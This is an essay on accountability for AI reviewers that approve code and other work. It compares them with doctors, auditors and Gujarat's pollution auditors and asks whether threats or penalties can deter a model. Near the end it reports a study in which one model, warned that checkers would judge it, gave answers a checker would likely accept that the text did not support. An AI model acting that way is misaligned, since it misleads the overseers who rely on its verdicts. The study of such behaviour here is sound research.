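# Holding AI reviewers to account: liability, reputation and track records

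## AI reviewers and the three things that keep human reviewers careful

An AI reviewer is a model, together with its instructions and tools, that checks work such as a code change, payment, insurance claim or plan, and approves or rejects it. Organisations have long had a second person check important work before it takes effect, and an AI reviewer takes over that job.

Clients can sue a human reviewer, a licensing body can end the reviewer's career, and colleagues remember who approved work that went badly wrong. A model that starts afresh at each task faces none of this. Anyone who gives a model the power to approve things therefore needs to know how these consequences keep human reviewers careful.

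### Propose, review, carry out

AI reviewers often sit in the middle of a pipeline in which one AI system proposes something, another reviews it, and a third carries out what the reviewer approved. One source of this idea in AI safety is Drexler's "open agency" proposal, in which some models should generate plans, diverse and independent critics should help select among them, and other agents should implement the choice within set budgets and schedules. The proposal describes these roles but doesn't specify what fills them, so one model could in principle play them all. A firm that buys the whole pipeline from a single provider (the company that makes the model and supplies access to it) therefore does not get independent critics just by splitting up the work.

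Software is the clearest example in practice. In November 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced a set of agents in *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026). The agents review pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase that wait for someone to accept them), fix them and approve the ones that a team's policy allows. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) follows one real change through the system. Some documentation had confused a customer, and a product manager asked a Claude tool whether a fix was under way. The tool wrote the correction and opened a pull request. The reviewing agent found no reason to block it, a documentation reviewer signed off, the approving agent passed it, and the correction was in the codebase that evening.

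A person started that change, but The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports that, under the right policy and with the code host's automatic merging switched on, a change can go from pull request to merged code with nobody touching it. The article also repeats Anthropic's warning that the agents may miss bugs and security holes. Anthropic had taken a different position when it introduced the reviewing agent on its own. It said in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that the agent would not approve pull requests because that was "still a human call".

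Meta did this earlier and on a larger scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR that sorts changes by who or what wrote them, screens out sensitive ones, and scores each for its risk of causing a production incident. A language model then reads the change and can accept it only if every part falls into a category on a safe list, such as removing dead code or adding tests, and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. An accepted change goes in after some final mechanical checks. By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed over 535,000 changes and landed over 331,000 of them, at a rate that had reached 25,000 a day.

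### Why firms hand review to a model

Code review used to keep up with code writing because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, which Osmani (2026) calls a happy accident in *Agentic Code Review*. Coding agents removed that advantage. Wang (2026) reports in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the number of changes landing each day in Anthropic's main codebase rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, and nobody hires reviewers that fast.

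The best outside evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI, and ten months later they roughly had. The total volume of pull requests reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier size, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

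People also commented on a smaller share of the pull requests they still reviewed. Pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% of the total to about 21%, while those a person approved without comment stayed at around half. Much of the AI review at this company consisted of comments for people to read, and the company began approving some changes automatically only late in the study. This is one company, keen on AI and with no cap on its spending on coding tools, so other firms may have changed less. But one would expect a shift in the same direction wherever code becomes easier to write but not to read.

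None of these firms saw an obvious drop in quality. He and colleagues found that the share of changes that engineers later reverted (undid) stayed flat. Wang reports that this share fell by more than 40% between June and September on the team that builds Anthropic's coding tool, though this is a company figure that no outsider has checked. At Meta, Adams and colleagues report that RADAR's changes had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of other changes.

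I would not put much weight on any of this evidence, least of all the Meta comparison, because RADAR accepts only changes that its own filters have already marked as low-risk. Those changes should cause fewer incidents even if the language model contributed nothing. Revert counts include only the defects that somebody noticed and chose to undo. He and colleagues acknowledge that their own measures cover a short period and can miss both defects and incidents.

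### Misses and false alarms

These figures leave out how often the reviewer approves something it should have stopped. A *miss* is a seriously defective item that the reviewer approved, and the *miss rate* is the share of seriously defective items that are misses. If 20 seriously defective changes come in and the reviewer approves 2, the miss rate is 10%, however many sound changes came in with them. A *false alarm* is a sound item that the reviewer rejected.

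Both errors matter because a reviewer can easily eliminate either one alone, by rejecting everything to avoid misses or approving everything to avoid false alarms. The miss rate is harder to estimate because its denominator includes defects that nobody has found yet.

### A doctor, a building inspector and an auditor

Human reviewers make the same two errors, and three mechanisms are supposed to keep the number down.

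Personal liability means that the person who made a mistake is legally responsible for the harm it causes. If a radiologist misses a tumour on a scan and reports it clear, the patient can sue for negligence. The patient wins damages by showing that a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour and that the delay did harm. An insurer or hospital often pays the damages, but the radiologist still has to go through the lawsuit.

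A licence is permission to do the work, and whoever grants it can take it away. Where building inspectors need a licence, the licensing body can suspend or revoke the licence of one who passes the wiring in a block of flats without opening a single panel. That inspector then cannot sign for any building in the body's territory. A complaint or a spot check may be enough to prompt this, even if nobody has been hurt.

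Reputation keeps reviewers careful because a reviewer who loses it can lose customers. An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are fair, and since investors can seldom check the accounts themselves, much of what the company pays for is the auditor's name. If the accounts turn out to be wrong a year later, investors trust that name less, and the next client has less reason to pay for it.

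The three overlap in practice (an auditor can lose a licence, and a radiologist has a reputation). How much any of them changes the way people work is an empirical question.

### Five jobs under one word

People use "accountability" for all of this, and the word covers a lot. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, cite a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. Their own survey asks what accountability is *for*, which is more useful here. Its answers sort into five jobs:

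1. Deterring carelessness. People take care now because of consequences that would follow later. Much of the literature that Cranefield and Oren survey treats this kind of control as the main purpose of accountability.
2. Removing bad reviewers. Professional bodies won a monopoly on practice in return for policing the competence of their members.
3. Telling buyers whom to trust. Someone who submits to scrutiny and comes through it has given outsiders a signal of competence that they could not have got for themselves.
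4. Compensating victims. Money goes to whoever the error harmed. This is one remedy among several; others are putting the error right and making sure that it does not happen again.
5. Teaching the profession. When a failure gets a public hearing, others in the same line of work learn what people expect of them and what goes wrong.

Lawsuits, licensing and reputation divide these jobs unevenly. Lawsuits compensate people who have been harmed, which is not a licensing board's main job. A board can remove a bad doctor from practice, whereas a lawsuit may leave the doctor practising with a higher insurance premium. Reputation informs buyers but does nothing for people already harmed.

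The jobs can also be done separately. An insurer can compensate a patient after the doctor has died and can no longer be deterred. A board can remove an inspector whom no threat would have made careful. Of the five jobs, only deterrence depends on what reviewers expect to happen to them, so a reviewer that expects no consequences is a problem for deterrence in particular.

Accountability also has a drawback. Cranefield and Oren cite the political scientists March and Olsen, who observed that people who know they may have to answer for a decision become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. Such caution would lead a reviewer to raise more false alarms.

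### When a threat makes a reviewer careful

Deterrence has a simple condition. A reviewer takes care when the chance of getting caught, times the loss that would follow, times the weight the reviewer puts on the future, exceeds the cost of taking care:

$$p \times L \times \delta > c$$

Here $p$ is how much carelessness on this one item raises the chance of getting caught, $L$ is the loss if that happens (damages, lost earnings, lost clients), $\delta$ (between 0 and 1) is how much a loss that far in the future matters today, and $c$ is the cost of doing the check properly.

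In the wiring example, with invented numbers, opening the panels takes the inspector an hour, worth 60 dollars. Skipping them adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance of losing, five years from now, a licence worth 200,000 dollars in future earnings. The inspector discounts the loss by a tenth for each year of delay, so $\delta$ is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59. The threat is then worth 0.001 × 200,000 × 0.59, or about 118 dollars. That is more than 60, so the inspector opens the panels. If only a quarter as many of these lapses were traced to the person who signed, the threat would fall to about 30 dollars and the inspector would skip the panels.

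Inspectors don't do this calculation on site, and many people are careful out of pride or because they think about who will live in the flats. For them $c$ is close to zero and the threat hardly matters, so the formula applies mainly to everyone else. Its left-hand side is a product, so one factor near zero keeps it small even if the others are large. A model with no earnings to lose and no memory of its last task has trouble supplying more than one of these factors.

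### A payments system with 200,000 changes a year

These figures, again invented, illustrate the size of the problem. A payments company uses an AI reviewer to check 200,000 changes a year to its system. The company is the *deployer*, the firm that uses the model to approve work. One change in 200, or 1,000 a year, has a serious defect, and each defect the reviewer misses costs the company 50,000 dollars on average. Every six months the company replaces the reviewer with a new *version*, meaning a new fixed combination of model weights, instructions, tools and settings.

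Without review, the defects would cost 50 million dollars a year. At a miss rate of 10%, 100 of them get through each year and cost 5 million dollars. Each percentage point of the miss rate costs half a million dollars a year. Over its six months, a single version is given work containing 500 serious defects and misses 50.

Add one more assumption, that the reviewer also rejects 1 sound change in 100, and the year looks like this:

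| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously defective | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Sound | 197,010 | 1,990 | 199,000 |

About two in three of the reviewer's rejections are false alarms. It makes the right call on just under 99% of changes, but a reviewer that approved everything without looking would be right on 99.5%. Overall accuracy is close to useless when defects are this rare, so it makes more sense to judge a reviewer mainly by its miss rate, while also tracking its false alarms.

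Reviewing is cheap. GitLab's *Unblock agentic software delivery with governed code review* (2026) advertises AI review at a flat 0.25 dollars each, so all 200,000 reviews would cost 50,000 dollars, the same as one average miss. The six-month replacement schedule is a bigger problem, because if a defect takes eight months to appear, the version that approved it will always have been replaced by then.

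## What liability, licensing and reputation do to human reviewers' work

If the condition for deterrence is right, reviewers who stand to lose more, or who are more likely to get caught, should miss less. Testing this requires two groups of reviewers who differ only in the threat they face, and an independent way to find out which items they wrongly approved. Researchers rarely have both. Careful studies compare doctors under different threats, but they mostly measure how patients fared, and treating a patient involves much more than checking. Auditing is closer to pure reviewing, but nobody knows how many bad accounts auditors approve without anyone noticing. An experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closest to meeting both requirements.

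### Doctors under the threat of a lawsuit

Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, searched for studies published between 1990 and November 2019 that related the risk of malpractice suits to the quality or safety of care. They found 37. The studies measured risk in many ways, from insurance premiums and past claims to state laws that limit what patients can win, and their designs varied too much to combine into one estimate. The team counted results instead:

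| What the studies measured | Studies | No association with liability risk | Some association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetric care, such as birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Some studies appear in more than one row. The last column is generous, because it includes studies with only limited evidence and studies where the association appeared in only some analyses. Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care.

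A count like this gives the same weight to a large study and to a small one that could hardly have detected an effect. Sage and Underhill point to a bigger problem in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial in the same issue. In 21 of the 37 studies, the measure of risk included the number of claims, the cost of claims or the cost of insurance, all of which poor care can increase. A hospital with careless doctors attracts more lawsuits, so even if those lawsuits make its doctors somewhat more careful, the data will show high risk alongside poor care, and the benefit will be invisible.

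Changes in the law are a cleaner test, because a legislature changes the threat for careful and careless doctors alike. Some US states have capped damages for harms such as pain and suffering, which lowers the loss $L$ in the formula. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, lists the states with caps as Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas. The best evidence in medicine that the size of the threat matters comes from Zabinski and Black, who compared preventable injuries in hospitals before and after such caps. The caps went along with more preventable injuries, according to *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022), a notice from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

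Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, used hospital discharge records and quality measures modelled on those of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, and found no decline in quality after states capped damages. They also studied how states define negligence, which most of this literature ignores. Quality seemed to improve when a state began to expect a higher standard of care from doctors, but they found no sign that it fell when a state changed its law in a way that arguably excused lower-quality care.

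If fear of lawsuits were keeping the quality of care up, relaxing the standard should have lowered it, but quality didn't fall. One explanation is that doctors mostly learn from a higher standard what good care now involves, and once they have learned to practise that way they don't go back. The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best, but it would account for why the standard could matter more than the size of the damages.

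Damages caps only reduce the threat of a lawsuit, but US federal law removes it for some military patients. An active-duty patient whom a military doctor treats on a base cannot sue for malpractice. The patient's spouse can sue over treatment in the same hospital, and the same active-duty patient can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital under contract to the military. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used these differences to estimate the effect of the threat.

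Frakes and Gruber had records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013 and focused on inpatients. They compared active-duty patients treated on and off base, then subtracted the same difference among patients who could sue in either place, to separate the effect of immunity from other differences between the two kinds of hospital. They also used the closure of some base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients from care where they couldn't sue to care where they could.

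*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that doctors' immunity from lawsuits cut spending on inpatients by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Two methods gave about the same estimate. Most of the difference arose at the diagnosis stage, where patients who couldn't sue got 22% less testing.

Diagnostic testing is the part of medicine most like reviewing, so this medical result matters most here. The threat of a lawsuit led to more testing, but the extra testing didn't visibly help patients. However, active-duty patients are healthier than the general population, so there were fewer serious illnesses to miss, and deaths and readmissions are crude measures of missed diagnoses. Military doctors are also more likely than others to be on a salary, so they may have less to gain from ordering tests.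 Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive".

Being sued is frightening but changes little. Sage and Underhill argue that the threat only works if doctors believe that good care keeps them out of court. Research older than the period Mello and colleagues covered tended to find that many patients injured by negligence never sue, while some sue without good grounds. Doctors also know little about the law in their own state and go by rumour and the price of insurance.

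In the formula, this means a small $p$. If lawsuits are almost random, a doctor can face a high chance of being sued, but being careful hardly lowers it. Sage and Underhill add that lack of motivation may not cause most medical errors, and that blame can make doctors less open about their errors.

### Auditors who became harder to sue

The threat of lawsuits against auditors of US public companies has shrunk. Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan, in *The Changing Landscape of Auditor Litigation and Its Implication for Audit Quality*, collected federal class actions against auditors from 1996 to June 2016. About 10% of securities class actions named an auditor over the whole period, but only about 5% did in each of the last five years. Judges dismissed 23% of claims under Rule 10b-5, the securities-fraud rule that shareholders mainly use against auditors, in 1996–1998 and 69% in 2011–2013.

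Better auditing can't fully explain the fall in lawsuits against auditors. *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability* (Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan, 2020) looked at severe restatements, where a company corrects its published accounts and net income falls by at least 10%. A restatement is the closest thing in auditing to a known miss, because it means the auditor passed accounts that were wrong. Over time, shareholders became less likely to sue the auditor after a severe restatement.

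Some of the decline followed two Supreme Court rulings. *Tellabs* (2007) dealt with how much evidence of intent shareholders must show at the start of a case, and *Janus* (2011) narrowed who counts as having made a false statement. Lower courts had applied different rules in different regions, so each ruling changed the threat of lawsuits more in some regions than in others. *Tellabs* made lawsuits easier in some regions and harder in others.

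In the earlier version, Honigsberg and colleagues reported that audit quality fell where a ruling had made it harder to sue auditors, and rose where *Tellabs* had made it easier. They measured quality by restatements and by how strongly share prices reacted to surprises in a company's earnings, a rough sign of how much investors trust the figures.

An effect that runs in both directions would be strong evidence of deterrence. But in the 2020 version, Honigsberg and colleagues found only limited evidence that *Tellabs* changed auditors' exposure to lawsuits, and the abstract makes no claim about audit quality. If the ruling barely changed the threat of lawsuits, it is hard to see how that threat could have changed the audits. The evidence that *Janus* reduced auditors' liability is much stronger, so the drop in quality after that ruling is more believable, though that finding comes only from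 the earlier version.

A third Supreme Court case, *StoneRidge* (2008), also made it harder for investors to sue auditors. An audit failure normally brings both lawsuits and a damaged reputation, but this ruling changed only the risk of lawsuits, so it helps separate their effects. Brown, Heron, Levy and Zur report on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (*How Has Decreased Litigation Risk Changed U.S. Audit Firm Behavior?*) that the four largest audit firms then took on more clients with a high risk of lawsuits and dropped fewer of them. Fees for these clients fell, and auditors gave them fewer going-concern opinions, which are warnings that a company may not survive.

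Brown and her co-authors interpret the drop in warnings as a drop in quality. They may be right, but the number of warnings alone can't show that, because an auditor who gives no warning has missed a failure if the company then goes bankrupt and avoided a false alarm if it survives.

Evidence from Taiwan separates these two errors. After an investor-protection centre sued audit partners there, those partners failed less often to warn about clients heading for bankruptcy. Their false alarms (warnings about clients that survived) did not change significantly. The improvement came mainly from partners whose client had gone bankrupt in the case that led to the lawsuit. Fear could explain this, but so could learning, since someone who has watched a client collapse knows better what to look for. The cases were also skewed towards large claims, and the effect of being sued may differ from the effect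 of the threat on people who have not been sued.

Liability can also improve a review when it falls on someone other than the reviewer. Between 2000 and 2015, some US states rejected a legal rule, which moved legal risk from auditors towards their clients. Temple University's *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality* describes research by Park and colleagues, who found that these clients then paid higher audit fees and restated their accounts less often. Park and colleagues conclude that clients with more at stake demanded better audits and paid for them. Audits should have got worse if fear of lawsuits were what kept auditors careful. The summary gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much this matters.

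### Good names and licences

Arthur Andersen is the standard example of a reviewer destroyed by lost reputation. It was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and the auditor of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in December 2001. In January 2002 Andersen disclosed that its staff had destroyed Enron documents. Clients left, prosecutors charged the firm, and in June a jury convicted it of obstructing justice. It stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm did not recover.

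The share prices of Andersen's other clients fell in the days after it disclosed that it had shredded Enron documents. Some researchers took the fall as a measure of what an auditor's reputation is worth, since investors seemed to trust accounts less once Andersen's reputation was damaged. Others objected that much of the fall would have happened anyway, because the same days brought bad news for the whole market and for energy companies, which made up a large share of Andersen's clients. The firm's collapse doesn't settle the question, because clients had good reason to leave an auditor facing criminal charges whatever they thought of its work.

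Even if the reputational reading is right, it shows only that the loss $L$ was very large. Andersen approved Enron's accounts although it had that much to lose all along.

A reviewer's reputation also depends on who is judging it. Companies usually pay the auditors and credit rating agencies that assess them, so a good reputation with investors can conflict with a good reputation with clients. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave their top rating to many collateralised debt obligations (investments built from bundles of loans). Of those that Standard & Poor's rated AAA in 2005–2007, 80% had fallen below investment grade by mid-2009, according to an early draft of *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012).

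From 1996, a court order required industrial plants in Gujarat, India, with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited the plant three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Plants chose and paid their own auditors, so an auditor could win business by becoming known as lenient. The problem was severe, and many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or stopped auditing.

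Gujarat also had a licensing system that was strict on paper. Each audit team needed members with particular degrees and had to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could withdraw the certificate of any auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

The regulator thought the reports were worthless and barely looked at them. A proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, but plants paid about 24,000 on average, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. A licence did little in Gujarat because the chance of losing it was close to zero. The case therefore tests weak enforcement more than licensing itself, and it doesn't show what a licensing body that regularly checked work and withdrew certificates would achieve.

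### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change how this market operated. Their sample was all 473 plants that qualified for private audits in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half of the plants into a new system at random and left the rest to hire auditors as before. The new system ran for two years and had four parts:

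1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, at the same spot and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but got no notice of the visits.
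4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the team also back-checked a sample of plants still under the old system, so it could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

Under the old system the reports were badly wrong. For airborne particles from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, while the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. About 73% of auditors' readings were bunched between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-check readings. If plants had been keeping their emissions just under the limit, the back-check readings would have bunched there too.

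Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as meeting the standard. This is the share of all readings, including the clean ones. About 44% of back-check readings broke the limit, so auditors missed about 65% of the violations if they raised no false alarms, and more if they raised some.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. If violations were about as common in plants under the new system as in the others, auditors there missed about 12% of them. They still understated some particle readings. In their reports, 39% of these readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in back-checks.

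Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 firms in the second year), and they reported plants as compliant 18 percentage points less often under the new system. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the new system attracted more honest auditors. The same firm, with the same licence and reputation, reported differently depending on who had chosen it, who was paying it and who might check its work.

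Duflo and colleagues can't separate the effects of the four parts, because the sample was too small to test each part alone and every plant in the new system got all four. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors were paid more but not checked, they could keep the money and carry on as before. If they were back-checked but not randomly assigned, those who wanted to be hired again would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If they were randomly assigned but paid too little, they couldn't afford to take the measurements.

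The evidence on individual parts of the new system is weaker. When accuracy began to affect pay at the start of the second year, the pollution levels auditors reported jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary). The timing fits an effect of pay, but the comparison isn't experimental and depends on having modelled the trends before and after correctly. There are also tentative signs that auditors who had recently had a back-check became more accurate at plants under the old system, where back-checks were new. They may have concluded that someone could check their work there too.

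The higher fee probably mattered more because it paid for the measurements than because it gave auditors more to lose if the regulator withdrew their certificates. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than under the old system, while the fee rose by only about 21,000, so on average there was little extra profit to protect.

Better reports also led to less pollution. About six months after the last audit, the team measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The fall in air pollution was smaller and not statistically significant.

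The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant's pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 50% above the limit. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the average effect, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if extreme readings are capped. The researchers think those readings are genuine, because the plants had long records of violations.

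J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research centre that several of the authors belong to, puts the reduction in pollution at 28%. It also reports that Gujarat adopted the reforms, and that a computer system began randomly assigning auditors to plants across the state in March 2015. Nobody has shown that the gains last as long as the policy does. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade if, for example, back-checkers started colluding with auditors.

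### Which effects need a frightened reviewer

Some of these effects occur only because people fear a consequence. The clearest example is the extra diagnostic tests that doctors ordered for patients who could sue. Other examples are the rise in hospital injuries after damage caps, if that finding holds up, and the largest audit firms becoming less cautious about risky clients after *StoneRidge*. These effects appear in the data, but they are modest or disputed, and the military evidence suggests that some of the extra care had no benefit.

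Other effects come from the arrangements around the reviewer and don't depend on the reviewer being afraid. Reviewers know what to check when the standard is clearer. A client who bears more of the risk pays for a more thorough audit. Random assignment stops the party under review from choosing a lenient reviewer, and a sufficient fee covers the cost of actually taking the measurements.

Back-checks depend only partly on the reviewer's motives. They produce an independent estimate of how often a reviewer is wrong, which is useful even if the reviewer doesn't care about the result. But the auditors in the Gujarat experiment wanted bonuses and future work, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement would have remained without those motives.

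The lessons from Gujarat have a more basic limit. The auditors there mostly had the skills and equipment to find violations, but the old system gave them reasons not to look or not to report what they found. Changing their incentives was enough to make them report more of the actual violations. Neither fear of punishment nor a better fee will help a reviewer who tries hard and still can't recognise a defect, unless the fee pays for better tools or more time.

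## Why an AI reviewer cannot be deterred, and what consequences can still change

The pollution auditors in Gujarat were still in business when the back-check results arrived, and they wanted work the next year. By contrast, a deployer usually calls an AI reviewer to read one change, and the run ends when the model returns its verdict. One run of a model on one task is an *instance*. Models are *stateless* by default, meaning nothing carries over from one instance to the next unless someone adds a way to store it.

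A threat can make someone more careful only if they still exist when the consequence arrives, expect it, mind it, and can take more care in response. Whether an AI reviewer meets these conditions depends on whether "the reviewer" means a single instance, a model version, an agent that keeps a memory across many tasks, or the firm behind all of them.

### Who meets the requirements

| | Lasts until the consequence? | Expects it? | Minds it? | Can take more care? |
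|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | No, it ends within minutes | Only if its training or prompt covers it | Unknown | Yes, within the deployer's budget |
| Version | Only if the defect surfaces before replacement | Same as its instances | Unknown | Only through its instances |
| Agent with memory | Possibly | Yes, if its memory includes past consequences | Unknown | Yes, within the deployer's budget |
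| Firm | Usually | Yes | Yes, it loses money | Yes |

The instance fails the first requirement because the deployer mostly controls how much care it can take. The instance can open more files, run more tests or reason for longer, but only within limits the deployer sets.

The third requirement is the hardest to check. The consequence only has to get in the way of something the system is pursuing, whether or not the system has feelings. Training may have produced a reviewer that pursues correct verdicts, and that reviewer would take care without any threat, like the building inspector who thinks about who will live in the flats.

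An agent that has reviewed the same codebase for two years, with notes on which approvals went wrong, could meet the first two requirements, but memory alone isn't enough to meet the third.

In the deterrence condition, the trouble is in $\delta$, the weight on the future. It combines how much someone discounts a delay with whether they will still be there at the end of it. Separating the two gives

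$$p \times L \times (s \times \beta^{t}) > c$$

where $s$ is the chance that the reviewer still exists and is within reach when the consequence arrives, $\beta$ is the discount factor for one year, and $t$ is the delay in years. The building inspector had a $\beta$ of 0.9 and a $t$ of 5, and $s$ was close enough to 1 to ignore. For an instance $s$ is zero, so the whole left-hand side is zero, and raising the penalty $L$ can't change that.

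A version is a little more likely to still be in service when its misses come to light. If defects at the payments company took two months to surface, a version with a six-month life would still be in service when two thirds of its misses were found, the ones it approved in its first four months. If defects took four months to surface, that share would fall to one third.

People care about what happens after they die, which is why they write wills. A threat could deter an instance in the same way if the instance cared what happened to later copies of the model. That possibility matters for the argument in favour of punishing AI agents, but the simpler idea of putting the threat in the prompt should be dealt with first.

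### Threats and tips in the prompt

Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, has said that models tend to do better if you threaten them. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested this at the Wharton School in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?* (2025), using five models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. They used 198 PhD-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and 100 engineering questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark.

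Each model answered every question 25 times under each of nine prompts. One prompt was a plain baseline. The others included a threat to punch the model, a threat to report it to HR, offers of a thousand-dollar and a trillion-dollar tip, and an email warning that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it got every trial right.

On average, the threats and tips made no meaningful difference. Testing eight prompts on five models gave 40 comparisons with the baseline on each benchmark, of which only 5 were statistically significant on GPQA and 10 on MMLU-Pro. The shutdown email, the closest of the eight to what a reviewer might face, made the two Gemini models sharply worse on MMLU-Pro because they responded to the email instead of answering the question. The only large gain came from a story about a mother with cancer, which raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro by nearly 10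 percentage points.

Accuracy on single questions changed much more, rising by up to 36 points and falling by up to 35, and Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict which questions would benefit from which prompt. Some of this variation is probably due to chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, the gap between two sets of 25 trials has a standard deviation of about 14 points even when the prompts are identical, so thousands of such comparisons would produce a few gaps of more than 30 points.

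These models are old, and exam questions mostly test knowledge, whereas a reviewer also has to search thoroughly. The closest tests on newer models use different tasks. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort. One was counting the zeros in a large grid, which is tedious, much like checking a paper. Models that expected 50 cents per correct answer scored 68.6%, and models that expected nothing scored 68.1%. Some p-values in the accompanying regression exceed 1, which is impossible, so the raw averages are safer evidence.

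Belotti and colleagues conclude that models have no "effort margin" and always try as hard as their design allows. This conclusion is too strong, because they set reasoning effort to high where a model allowed it and capped each answer, including reasoning, at 2,048 tokens (fragments of text), which left little room to try harder. They also tested only rewards.

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) found that telling older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, that a task was meaningless made their answers shorter and worse. Prompts meant to motivate, including threats of punishment, raised the models' self-reported motivation but did not consistently improve their work. An AI reviewer's claim to be taking a warning seriously is therefore weak evidence that it is checking more carefully.

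In the most recent test, *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) asked three models to label a person's occupation, age and country using only a short text. Some texts gave a celebrity's name and only irrelevant details, such as long walks and a vegetable garden, so the correct answer was that the text doesn't settle it. Given plain instructions, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's real occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it did for an invented name. When the instructions also warned that experts would check the labels and that inaccurate annotators would lose their place on the project, the gap rose to 25.7 points. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, it stayed at or below 0.1 points with or without the warning.

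The threat pushed Luna towards answers that a checker would probably mark correct, even though the text didn't support them. A threatened reviewer might similarly approve a change with missing tests on the grounds that similar changes are usually fine, though nobody has tested that here. A plain instruction worked much better. The gap fell to zero when Wang and Song told the model that the person was not the celebrity and that it should label only what the text contained.

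No model in these experiments lost anything when it did badly. The threats were only words in a prompt, and if they improve a reviewer's work, they do so as instructions. A deployer can test a threatening prompt like any other wording and keep it if the reviewer misses fewer known defects, but that wouldn't show that the threat of a real penalty has any effect.

### The case for punishing the agent itself

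Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that the law can and should impose real consequences on AI agents. They start from the gap between what people ask for and what agents do. An agent's goals come from its training data, its training rewards, the provider's instructions, the user's request and whatever it encounters while working, and no person sees or controls all of these.

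They compare holding only the humans liable to a legal system in which, if a Walmart employee went on a killing spree, courts could punish Walmart but never the employee. Walmart should sometimes pay, but it often can't know what an employee is planning, and watching everyone constantly would cost too much. The employee knows the plan and can choose not to carry it out.

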